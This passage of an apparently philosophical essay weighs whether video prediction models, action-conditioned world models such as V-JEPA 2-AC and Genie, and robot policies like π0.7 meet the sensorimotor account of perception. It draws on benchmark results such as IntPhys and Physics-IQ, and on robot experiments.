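Reconstructing a whole object from one picture more directly tests how well a model predicts hidden parts. Liu and colleagues generated many views of each object with Zero-1-to-3, fitted a solid shape to them and compared it with the true shape. They divided the volume the two shapes share by the total volume the shapes cover together.

The score was 0.51 for scanned household objects, against 0.29 for the best competing method. If the two shapes are equally large, a score of 0.51 means that they share about two thirds of their volume. In cluttered scenes, where objects also hide one another, the score fell to 0.22, which corresponds to a little over a third. One competing method, MCC, usually estimated the visible surfaces well but often got the back wrong. The score counts visible and hidden parts together, so it does not show how accurate the guesses about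 the back were separately.

These tasks are generally harder than the one the infants faced with the rod behind a block, since the infants only had to treat two visible ends as parts of one object. The infants could also use motion, while Zero-1-to-3 receives one still picture, and whatever it adds must come from other objects in its training data.

### Whether the function is a contingency

The case for the model is that *f* has the form of an object-related contingency. Such a contingency is a rule for how the view of an object changes with movement, and *f* takes a view and a movement and returns the changed view. Running *f* over every value of *R* and *T* would produce something close to the set of distortions that O'Regan and Noë identify with seen shape. In Buhrmann and colleagues' terms, this is knowledge of the sensorimotor environment.

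Learning *f* passively is also less of a problem here than it was for the panning camera. A passive learner cannot always tell a moving camera from moving scenery, but O'Regan and Noë's definition of shape covers movement of either the object or the viewer. For an object on a plain background, walking a quarter of the way round it gives almost the same picture as giving it a quarter turn, apart from the lighting. A model can therefore learn the law of the object's shape without learning whether the object or the viewer moved.

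However, the camera change comes from outside the model. A person types in *R* and *T* or draws a path, and these don't describe any movement the model itself makes. Even interactive generators, which take a new movement at every step, get it from a user or another program. This seems the lesser difficulty, because a robot that measures its own joint positions can calculate how its camera has moved and pass the result to *f*.

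The harder problem is that Noë explains presence as access to the hidden side, while *f* provides a picture of it. He introduced access to explain how the world can seem detailed without a detailed picture in the head, so making the picture sharper would not turn it into access. A theorist who gives prediction a larger role could resist this argument. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has proposed that things seem present when the brain's model of them covers how sensory signals would change under many possible movements. On that view, *f* would supply an important part of what presence needs. Myin and colleagues reply that attunement needs no inner model. If they are right, *f* is unnecessary for presence, but that alone does not show that a system that moved and used *f* would lack presence.

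### When samples disagree about the back

Gao and colleagues gave their model a front view of a classical statue and asked several times for the back. Each random starting point produced a different but plausible back. Liu and colleagues found the same with everyday objects, whose hidden sides varied in shape and surface.

Disagreement of this kind does not by itself count against presence. Someone facing a stranger doesn't know what is printed on the back of his shirt, yet he still looks solid to her. She expects him to have a back that joins the front at the edges she can see, whatever the print turns out to be. The statues are similar in that every sample has a back that fits the front and only the details differ. The features the samples share are therefore the better candidate for presence, and the differences between them seem to reflect ignorance.

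Suppose half of all cups that look a certain way from the front have a handle at the back. If the model has learned this correctly, about 50 of 100 samples will show a handle. Another thousand samples will only give a more precise estimate of that 50%, whereas a person can lean over and find out whether this cup has a handle. Each sample also shows a definite cup, so someone has to draw several and compare them to see the model's uncertainty.

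Moving the virtual camera further does not help. Stable Virtual Camera generates long sequences in batches, which can contradict one another unless they share frames. When the camera circled a telephone booth three times, the surroundings changed between laps until the researchers made the system retrieve its earlier pictures of nearby viewpoints. The buildings and plants then stayed much the same, but because the system was matching later pictures to its first guess, a second lap could only confirm that guess.

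Myin and colleagues distinguish an experience that the world supports from one that nothing has yet contradicted. A frog-like creature that snaps at the reflection of a fly discovers its mistake when it moves to catch the fly. The model's statue is of the second kind, because the model cannot make any movement that would show that the real statue has a different back. A robot that used *f* to decide where to look, and then compared the camera's next picture with its guesses, could discover such a mistake. It could use the same disagreement between samples as a reason to look at the back.

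## Physical expectations learned from video alone

A person who watches a ball roll behind a box expects it to come out the other side, and is surprised if it doesn't. A model that learns by predicting recorded video might form similar expectations, because keeping track of a hidden ball makes it easier to predict what the video will show next. Researchers have tested this mainly by measuring models' prediction errors on impossible events and by having video generators continue real footage.

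### Predicting codes instead of pixels

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) introduced V-JEPA, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of a video. Each training clip lasts about three seconds and has 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. The training program cuts the clip into patches of 16 by 16 pixels that span two frames, which gives 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 patches. It then hides about 90% of them, in large blocks that cover the same part of the picture throughout the clip. If a block covered only one moment, the model could often copy the answer from the frames before and after.

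One network, the encoder *E*, turns the visible patches *x* into codes. Another, the predictor *P*, receives these codes and the positions Δ of the hidden patches *y*, and outputs a code for each hidden patch. A copy of the encoder, *Ē*, processes the whole clip and supplies the correct codes. Training reduces

‖*P*(*E*(*x*), Δ) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁,

the total absolute difference between the predicted codes and the correct ones. The copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights. If training adjusted both encoders directly, they could bring the error to zero by giving every patch the same code.

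A network that predicts pixels must reproduce the colour of every hidden point, including unpredictable details such as the ripples on a pond. V-JEPA can leave such details out of its codes. In a matched comparison, a small classifier correctly named the action in 73.7% of clips using V-JEPA's codes, and in 68.6% using the codes of a network trained to predict pixels.

### Surprise at impossible events

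Developmental psychologists show infants a possible event and a similar impossible one, and measure how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method to V-JEPA without training it for the task. The model receives the first few frames of a short window and predicts the codes of the rest. Its "surprise" is the difference between those predictions and the codes of what actually follows:

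*S* = ‖*P*(*E*(earlier frames)) − *Ē*(later frames)‖₁.

The program moves the window along the clip two frames at a time and averages the results. The two clips in a pair match except for the violation, such as a ball that never reappears. The model is right if the impossible clip has the higher average, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The main V-JEPA model was right on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real video. The table gives percentages for a smaller version, with untrained networks' scores in brackets. A dash means no result was reported.

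| Principle | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects go on existing | 86 (51) | 71 (54) | 72 (53) |
| Objects do not jump from place to place | 86 (51) | 65 (55) | – |
| Objects keep their shape | 84 (52) | – | – |
| Objects need support | – | 98 (58) | – |
| Objects fall | – | 75 (55) | No clear gain |
| Objects do not change their motion without a cause | – | 62 (54) | – |
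| Objects keep their colour | – | No clear gain | – |
| Solid objects do not pass through each other | – | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| An object moves when another hits it | – | No clear gain | – |

V-JEPA fails the gravity and solidity tests in InfLevel-lab because they depend on an earlier demonstration, for example of whether a cup has a bottom, and it can process only a few seconds of video at a time. For its failures with solidity and collisions in GRASP, Garrido and colleagues suggest that contact between objects may be too rare in the training videos, and that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

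Three other models did little better than untrained networks: VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison with the language models is less direct because they were tested on which clip they labelled impossible, not on their prediction errors.

A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. But V-JEPA's success depended on comparing matched pairs of clips. When an object failed to persist, the average error rose by only about 0.008, from a typical level of about 0.56. The error can easily vary by more than that between scenes, so judging a single clip is much harder.

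### Harder scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with realistic lighting, cluttered scenes and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA's score fell from 98% on the earlier test to 54%. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.6%, while people scored 96.4%. V-JEPA's earlier success therefore did not extend far beyond simple scenes.

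*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports only slightly better results. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of several video models judged about 55% to 68% of the clips from this test correctly. Video generators did about as well as models that only produce codes, which weakens the idea that predicting codes is essential.

Two studies from November 2026 question whether prediction error measures physical surprise. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the error over the whole picture with the error at the place and time of the violation. For a V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on infants' head-camera video, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, only the whole-picture measure was right, so the model was scored as correct because of errors elsewhere in the scene. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89% of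 pairs, though each was still often wrong.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on a simulated sphere that falls towards either a solid platform or an opening. In both settings, the sphere either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Only stopping is physically possible above the platform, and only falling is possible above the opening. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the sphere stopped, in both settings. Its error therefore seemed to reflect correct physical expectations above the opening and reversed ones above the platform.

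This is strong evidence that the error can depend on how an object moves, whether or not the movement is possible, but weaker evidence that V-JEPA 2 has learned nothing about solidity. Hristov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's codes. It classified 57.9% of IntPhys 2 clips correctly, compared with 49.2% for a model trained on pixels. The codes therefore contain some information about what is possible, but the error is an unreliable measure of it.

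### Continuing real footage

A video generator produces a visible prediction, so researchers can compare it with what happened. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using the Physics-IQ benchmark. The researchers filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three fixed positions. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds.

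Three of the four measures compare where things move, when they move and how much. The simplest divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. Suppose a real ball sweeps out a horizontal band 10 pixels tall, and the generated ball's band is 5 pixels too high. The bands share 5 pixels of their combined height of 15, which gives 0.33. Two real takes of the same event score 0.68 on average, because no two takes are identical. The generated ball would therefore score about half as much as a second real take. The fourth measure is the squared difference between pixels. The overall score is scaled so that a second real take gets 100.

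The best of the eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora scored only 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and 77.3% for VideoPoet. In a scene where someone lowers a burning match into water, Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear and catch fire.

Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. With eight models, only a very strong correlation would have been significant, so the two may still be related. But examples like the candle show that a video can look real and be physically wrong.

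Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They corrected both problems, changed the scoring and tested six newer models that start from a single frame.

| Model | Score with original descriptions | Score with improved descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
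| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Under the original scoring and descriptions, the best score for a video generator that starts from one frame rose from 22.8 in the first study to 35.4 for Wan 2.2. A single run of Sora 2 in October 2025 reached 42.8, but the service did much worse in April 2026.

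Sora 2 gained most from the improved descriptions, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement. All the real footage comes from fixed cameras, so when a generated view pans, the scoring program detects movement across the whole picture. A generator could show every domino falling correctly and still lose most of its points by panning. Physics-IQ therefore measures knowledge of events seen from one place, and it penalises the changes of view that matter most to the sensorimotor account.

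### Whether surprise shows sensorimotor knowledge

A supporter of these models could point out that a perceiver can master sensorimotor laws without being able to state them. V-JEPA cannot state that hidden objects persist, but in simple scenes its prediction error rises when a hidden object fails to reappear. Its expectations, like perceptual presence, concern things that are out of view. Object-related laws also cover the object's own movements as well as the viewer's, so a model that expects a turning block to keep its shape has arguably learned part of such a law.

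The objection is that these expectations concern what happens next in a scene, whatever the viewer does. V-JEPA's predictor has no input for the viewer's movement. Its extra input, Δ, specifies only where in the clip the hidden patches are. Garrido and colleagues write that the model "predicts the future only as an observer". It may predict that a ball will roll out from behind a box, but a person also knows that she could see the ball sooner by leaning to one side. As worlds A and B showed, being able to predict a recording is not enough to determine what an action would do.

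A surprised infant explores by looking longer, whereas V-JEPA's surprise is a number that researchers calculate by comparing two sets of codes and that the model does not use. Even a perfect score would therefore not meet the sensorimotor account's requirement that a perceiver exercise its mastery in what it does.

### Varying the viewpoint separately from the scene

Camera movement in the training footage weakens the objection about what the model has learned. When the camera moves, the correct code for a hidden patch depends on that movement, so V-JEPA's training rewards inferring the movement from the visible patches.

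Head-camera video should be especially useful if a moving camera is enough for learning physical expectations. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of such video from three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2 in the same study. Su and colleagues suggest adding data about the children's own movements. That is plausible, but the comparison provides little evidence about what is missing, because every model scored close to chance. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained a language model using feedback on its own answers, and it did not gain a general grasp of physics either.

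Some IntPhys 2 scenes have a moving camera, which sometimes turns away from an object and back. The models did not do consistently better or worse in these scenes. But the two clips in a pair differ in the physical event, not in camera movement, so the test does not measure whether a model can predict how a particular camera movement should change the view.

Wu and colleagues write the state of the world as *w* and the camera's configuration as *π*, and each frame depends on both. Tests of surprise mostly vary what happens to *w*. A test of viewpoint laws would keep *w* the same and vary *π*.

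Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels faces a table edge 1 metre away, a pillar at 2 metres and a wall at 10 metres. If the camera moves 10 centimetres to the right, the image of an object *Z* metres away shifts left by 1,000 × 0.1/*Z* pixels. That is 100 pixels for the table, 50 for the pillar and 10 for the wall. If the camera instead turns about 0.6 degrees to the right, all three shift by about 10 pixels.

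The first frames would show the whole room. In the later frames, the tester would hide the pillar but leave the table and wall visible so that the model could infer how the camera had moved. The tester would then compare the model's prediction with two versions of the hidden part.

| | Camera moves 10 cm right | Camera turns 0.6 degrees right |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar shifts 50 pixels | Lawful | Impossible |
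| Pillar shifts 10 pixels | Impossible | Lawful |

A model that only predicts large shifts poorly would have the higher error in the top row for both camera movements, much as V-JEPA 2's error was higher whenever the sphere stopped. If the model had learned the viewpoint law, its error would be higher in whichever case is impossible. The object must be one that cannot move independently, because a chair, for example, might have slid across the floor while the camera moved. Aw and colleagues' network, which fills in a later frame from a tenth of its patches, could be tested this way with little change.

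Success would show that a model's expectations cover changes of viewpoint as well as events in a scene. The model would still infer the camera's movement from the picture, not from a command it had issued.

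## World models and video generators that take actions as input

A model can receive movement as an input instead of inferring it from the picture. An action-conditioned world model predicts the next observation from past observations and a given action. It can therefore make one prediction for a camera that turns left and another for a camera that stays still.

### What an action input adds

In its simplest form, such a model computes

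*ô′* = *f*(*o*, *a*),

where *o* is the current observation, *a* is the action and *ô′* is the predicted next observation. If someone keeps *o* the same and tries different values of *a*, the predictions differ only because of the action. For small changes, the slope ∂*f*/∂*a* corresponds to ∂*s*/∂*m* in Buhrmann and colleagues' sensorimotor environment. The function therefore has the form of a sensorimotor contingency.

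In world A, a motor pans the camera at random. A video predictor that doesn't receive the motor's commands can learn only how often the picture shifts. One that does would learn that the picture shifts after every pan command and at no other time. Zero-1-to-3 takes camera movement as input, but the objects it draws stay still. In a world model, an action can also change the scene, for instance by knocking over a cup.

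The form alone is weak evidence of perception, because a formula that gives a room's temperature for each radiator setting has the same form. To say that a system perceives, we also need to know whose movement *a* stands for and whether the system uses the predictions.

### V-JEPA 2 and a robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a model on video with no input for actions, and added actions later. In the first stage, an encoder with up to a billion weights learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, as the original V-JEPA did. It trained on over a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, and a million photographs treated as videos in which nothing moves.

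The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights, calling the result V-JEPA 2-AC. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm by remote control. Seven numbers describe the robot's hand in each frame: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. The action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, such as a move of 5 centimetres to the left, rather than the commands sent to the motors.

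The predictor *P* receives the actions, hand states *s* and codes for the frames so far, and outputs a code for the next frame. Training reduces

‖*P*(*a*₁, *s*₁, *E*(*x*₁), …, *a<sub>k</sub>*, *s<sub>k</sub>*, *E*(*x<sub>k</sub>*)) − *E*(*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub>)‖₁,

where *x<sub>k</sub>* is a frame and *E* is the frozen encoder. A second term makes the model predict two steps ahead using its own first prediction, so that errors build up less quickly. The recordings include failed attempts, and the model received no information about which attempts had succeeded or what the operator was trying to do.

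To check whether the action affected the predictions, the researchers turned the predicted codes back into pictures. They gave the model the same arm movement twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. In the predicted pictures, the cup moved with the closed gripper but stayed in place when the gripper was open. This is one example rather than a measured success rate, but we would not expect this difference if the model had only learned how such videos usually continue.

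### Choosing a movement by predicting its result

V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't output movements. A search program uses it to find them. A person supplies a picture *x*<sub>goal</sub> of how the scene should look, and the program looks for the action that minimises

‖*P*(*a*; *s*, *E*(*x*)) − *E*(*x*<sub>goal</sub>)‖₁,

the difference between the predicted code and the code of the goal picture. It tries 800 random actions, keeps the 10 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and draws new candidates from the range those 10 cover. After 10 such rounds, the robot makes the movement that the program has settled on. The camera then takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

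Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, without collecting any training data there. They compared it with Octo, which learned to output movements directly by copying demonstrations. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings before further training on Droid. The table gives average success rates over 10 trials in each laboratory.

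| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

A difference of five percentage points is a single trial, so the two systems were about equally good at moving with a box. With the cup, Octo did worse by margins too large to be luck, despite its larger collection of robot recordings. However, the systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the benefit of prediction.

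The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to plan movements in one of the laboratories. It reached positions in 80% of trials. It grasped the box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2-AC in that laboratory, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. It took four minutes per movement, even though it tried only 80 candidates in each round, compared with V-JEPA 2-AC's 800. This smaller search may partly explain why it did worse.

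For the pick-and-place tasks, a person supplied V-JEPA 2-AC with pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and the program switched between them after a fixed number of steps. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that planning such a task without intermediate pictures is harder, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. They also note that people would often prefer to state a goal in words.

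Even so, the results are good evidence that a system can learn to guide an arm by sight without having controlled its input in training. There was more than 16,000 times as much web video as robot video, and human operators made every movement in the robot video. The passive Atari player also had a full record of someone else's actions, yet it failed when it had to act. One reason for the difference may be that the Atari player could pick moves that were rare in its data. Assran and colleagues' search program considered only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones are uncommon in the training data.

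### When the camera is somewhere else

V-JEPA 2-AC works less well when the camera is in an unfamiliar place. It receives movements measured from the robot's base but doesn't receive the camera's position, so it has to infer from the picture which way "left" is for the robot, often without the base in view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand, chose one that worked well and kept it for all the experiments.

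To measure the problem, they had the arm make some 200 random movements with the camera at various angles around the table, between about 35 and 85 degrees from the robot's base. For each movement, the search program found the action that, according to the model, best explained the change between the pictures taken before and after it. Its answers were off by about 1.6 centimetres on average, for movements of about 5 centimetres. Most of the error was a rotation, as if the model had turned the robot's axes by an angle that was fixed for each camera position and changed almost linearly as the camera moved.

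The robot could often still reach its goal because it took a new picture after every movement. Suppose the model misjudges direction by an angle *θ* but gets the distance *D* to the goal right. After one movement, the hand is

2*D* sin(*θ*/2)

from the goal. If *θ* is 30 degrees and the hand starts 10 centimetres away, the remaining distance is 5.2 centimetres after one movement, 2.7 after two and 1.4 after three. A robot that planned once and then stopped looking would end up 5.2 centimetres off. If *θ* were more than 60 degrees, each movement would take the hand further away, and looking again would not help.

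The new pictures correct the model's estimate of where the hand is, but its weights stay fixed, so it misjudges the tenth movement by the same angle as the first. Assran and colleagues describe a remedy that they did not use in their experiments. The robot would make random movements, compare them with the movements the model inferred, and calculate the rotation that best maps one set onto the other. O'Regan and Noë's engineers do much the same when they press levers to find out what each one moves. A robot that did this would discover part of its own sensorimotor contingencies, and it would have to act to do so.

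### The Genie models

Google DeepMind's Genie models also take actions as input, but they generate worlds for someone else to explore. The first appeared in early 2024 and made two-dimensional worlds, according to Wikipedia's *Genie (world model)*. It learned from video without action labels, using latent actions instead.

Google DeepMind (2024) then introduced Genie 2, which generates a three-dimensional world from a single picture. A person or an AI agent moves through it with a keyboard and mouse. Its interactions lasted less than 20 seconds, according to BGR's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, Claims It Can Create Video Game Worlds*.

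*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that builds a world from a written description and runs in real time at 24 frames per second. It generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's latest action. It stores no three-dimensional model of the scene and, as Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains, uses no game engine. If the user bumps into a ball, the ball rolls because the model generates pictures of it rolling.

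Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory goes back about one minute. When a user looks back at a building after a minute, the model has to use information from about 1,440 frames earlier. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency an emergent capability, meaning nobody built it in separately. They do not describe the training data, so it is unclear whether Genie 3 learned from recorded controls, inferred codes or both.

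Users can also type instructions that change the weather or add a character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list as a limitation that an agent in the world does not necessarily make these changes itself and can perform only a narrow range of actions directly. This matters for the sensorimotor account because turning the view with a key resembles turning one's head, whereas changing the weather with a typed instruction does not resemble any bodily movement that has that effect.

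*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the latest version of Genie on 27 October 2026. It has sound, more advanced physics, more natural human movement and steering by Google's Gemini models. Some paying subscribers gained access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Users can start from a description or a picture, steer the camera with ordinary controls and change the scene in words. One of the Gemini models can take the frames as input, plan steps and check whether they have happened.

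Google acknowledges that objects and details in Genie 4 can drift during long sessions (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). Viewers of the published clips noticed a castle tower change from square to round. Popular AI rightly adds that such errors do not prove that the model lacks an internal map of the scene, since too little is public about how it works.

### Who explores a generated world

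A person exploring a Genie world presses a key, sees the view turn, and uses what she sees to decide where to go next. The generator determines what she will see after each movement, as a street does for a pedestrian. In Buhrmann and colleagues' terms, it takes the place of the environment and the sensors, while she remains the agent. This role gives no more reason to think that the generator sees her than to think that a street sees pedestrians or an ordinary game engine sees its player.

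On O'Regan and Noë's account, a perceiver uses its knowledge of how views change with movement in its own movements. The generator, unlike a street, has learned this, and may well have learned a great deal about it. It was also trained to respond to control inputs, which V-JEPA was not. But it applies what it has learned to the player's movements rather than its own.

A more ingenious reply treats the frames as the generator's actions and the player's key presses as its stimulation. The two are even regularly related, since a frightening picture may make the player turn back. But the generator doesn't choose pictures for the reactions they will produce. Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that Genie 3 has no information about the goal of an agent in its world and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions. A generator trained to keep people playing would be a harder case, but if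 it perceived anything, it would perceive the player rather than the scene in its frames.

Unlike a film viewer, the player can walk around a character to see his other side. Presence in Noë's sense depends on this kind of access. But in a Genie world, the character's back does not exist until the model generates it, and it may look different if she returns much later.

### Whether the planner perceives

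The robot that plans with V-JEPA 2-AC is a better candidate, because its predictions lead to movements that change what the camera receives. The candidate is the whole system of camera, encoder, predictor, search program and arm, because the predictor alone would return the same output if a person typed in the action. The table compares the systems on three tests: whether the actions are the system's own, whether its predictions guide them, and whether the world corrects its errors.

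| System | Who chooses the actions | Do the model's predictions guide them? | What corrects errors in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie with a human player | The player | No, the player decides from what she sees | Nothing outside the generator |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, given recorded actions | The person who operated the robot | No | Nothing |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, planning for a robot | The search program, given a goal picture | Yes | The camera's next picture, but only for the hand's position |
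| An agent in a generated world | The agent | Only if the agent plans with them | The generator, which may itself be wrong |

O'Regan and Noë credit the missile with mastery even though engineers choose its target, so on their account the planner doesn't lack mastery just because a person chooses its goal. The objection that the planner's actions are not really its own because of this has more force on Netland's view, since nothing is at stake for the robot if the cup falls.

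Some versions of the account don't require predictions to guide a perceiver's actions. Myin and colleagues hold that a perceiver needs no inner model, and Octo reached every position without predicting any pictures. When predictions do guide action, this shows that the model is using the law it has learned, because replacing the predictor with a faulty one would send the arm to the wrong place.

The planner still falls short of seeing as O'Regan and Noë describe it. Its camera never moves, in the recordings or in use, so it never encounters apparatus-related contingencies such as the shift of the image when an eye turns. It has partly mastered how the picture changes when its arm moves and when the arm moves a cup. Kittens that had never seen their paws had nearly the opposite problem: they could find their way around a room by sight but could not aim a paw.

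The planner also doesn't explore. The search program scores an action only by how closely the predicted picture matches the goal, so showing what is behind the box doesn't improve an action's score unless the goal picture shows it too. By contrast, Buhrmann and colleagues' simulated agent moved back and forth over a bump in a way that revealed whether the bump was narrow or wide. Designers could encourage a planner to explore by giving it a movable camera and, for instance, rewarding movements for which its predictions disagree.

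### Agents inside a generator

DeepMind intends its generators to be used for training AI agents. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe a trial meant to check that Genie 3 worlds would suit future training. Researchers gave SIMA, an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, goals in several of these worlds, and it pursued them by sending movement commands. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report no success rates, and the trial does not show that an agent learns useful skills there.

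An agent trained this way would at least choose its own movements and receive their results. The mice in the virtual corridor did the same, and their brains learned to predict the motion of the walls from their running. A generated world could teach an agent similar laws if the generator applied them reliably. But the corridor software moved the walls by a fixed rule, while Genie generates whatever its training makes likely.

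An agent trained in a generator would learn the generator's errors. Suppose an agent has left a key in a room. Going back takes 10 steps, and finding another key takes 15. If keys stay where they are, the agent should go back. If the key disappears from the generated room half the time, going back takes 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5 steps on average, so training would teach the agent to look for a new key at once. The agent would have mastered the contingencies of the generator, in which things can disappear when the agent looks away. Gibson's test for hidden things, moving back to look, would be unreliable there.

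The agent might still count as perceiving within the generated world. It acts, its input changes in mostly lawful ways, and the next frame can show that its expectation was wrong. It is harder to say what the agent perceives, because a generated picture of a castle has no real castle behind it. If someone gave the agent a real camera to steer, Degenaar and O'Regan would judge it by its skill with that camera, not by where it had trained. Habits it had learned from the generator's errors would then lead to mistakes, which it could correct only if it kept learning.

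## Robot policies built from vision-language models

Many robots run a vision-language-action policy, which outputs movements directly, without a search program like the one V-JEPA 2-AC relies on. Developers build the policy by taking a multimodal language model, which roboticists usually call a vision-language model, and training it further on robot data. This gives a passively trained model a body, which could be enough to make it a perceiver on some versions of the sensorimotor account.

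### From pictures to joint movements

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the general form of such a policy as

P(*A* | *I*, *q*, *ℓ*),

where *I* stands for the camera images, *q* for the positions of the robot's joints and *ℓ* for the instruction. The output *A* is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements.

π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, is one of the best-documented examples. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language model of 4 billion weights and added an "action expert", a smaller network of 860 million weights that produces the movements. The policy receives current pictures from a camera at the front of the robot and one on each wrist, along with pictures from the previous few seconds. The action expert produces movements in chunks of 50 steps, which last one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out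 15 or 25 of these steps before it switches to a new chunk based on newer pictures.

The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. The training program mixes a recorded chunk *A* with random noise *ε*,

*A<sub>τ</sub>* = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*,

where *τ* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The expert receives the mixture and learns to output *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. In use, it starts with noise and reaches a movement in five steps. This lets it settle on one of several good movements. If half of the human operators pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the cup.

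Most such policies learn mainly from demonstrations, in which people operate the robot by remote control. Ai and colleagues added failed attempts, runs by earlier policies, first-person video of people, and pictures and text from the web. They labelled robot recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the policy, they always request the top quality score and no mistakes.

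For some tasks, a second model generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues found that training was much faster with these images, because the policy only had to learn which movement leads from the current view to the one in the image. The policy thus learns a sensorimotor contingency in reverse, and learns it as a skill, which is close to O'Regan and Noë's practical mastery.

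The policy folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms in 80% of attempts, although its training data contained no laundry folding with those arms. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with them, succeeded in 80.6%. In the recordings, people using the smaller robot usually gripped the cloth at a tilt, but the policy gripped it from directly above, which suits the larger arms. The policy's success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones, though Ai and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to a policy with so much training data.

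### A closed loop in use, but not in training

In use, π0.7 operates in a closed loop because its movements change what its cameras receive. Two of the cameras are on the robot's wrists, so their images shift whenever the arms move, whatever is on the table. The policy therefore encounters apparatus-related contingencies, which V-JEPA 2-AC's fixed camera never produced.

Imitation training has no such loop. The policy receives a recorded picture and outputs a chunk of actions, which the training program compares with what the operator did. The next picture is the same whatever the policy outputs. The policy is therefore like the passive kitten in the carousel, except that it also receives a record of the active kitten's steps.

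Skilled operators seldom make the mistakes that a policy makes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from them. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each second of a 200-second task. If it can never recover, it will complete 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its attempts. If it recovers from nine mistakes out of ten, it will complete 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The passive Atari player had a similar problem with moves that were rare in its partner's games.

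### Learning from its own attempts

A policy can fill this gap by practising. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, let an earlier policy attempt each task on a real robot. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate how many steps remained until success. The researchers used it to score each movement by its advantage over the next *N* steps,

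advantage = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − *N*.

If the estimate falls from 60 to 45 over 10 steps, the advantage is +5, so the robot made more progress than expected. If it falls only to 58, the advantage is −8. The program labels each movement "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then trains the policy on all the labeled movements. In use, the policy always receives the label "positive".

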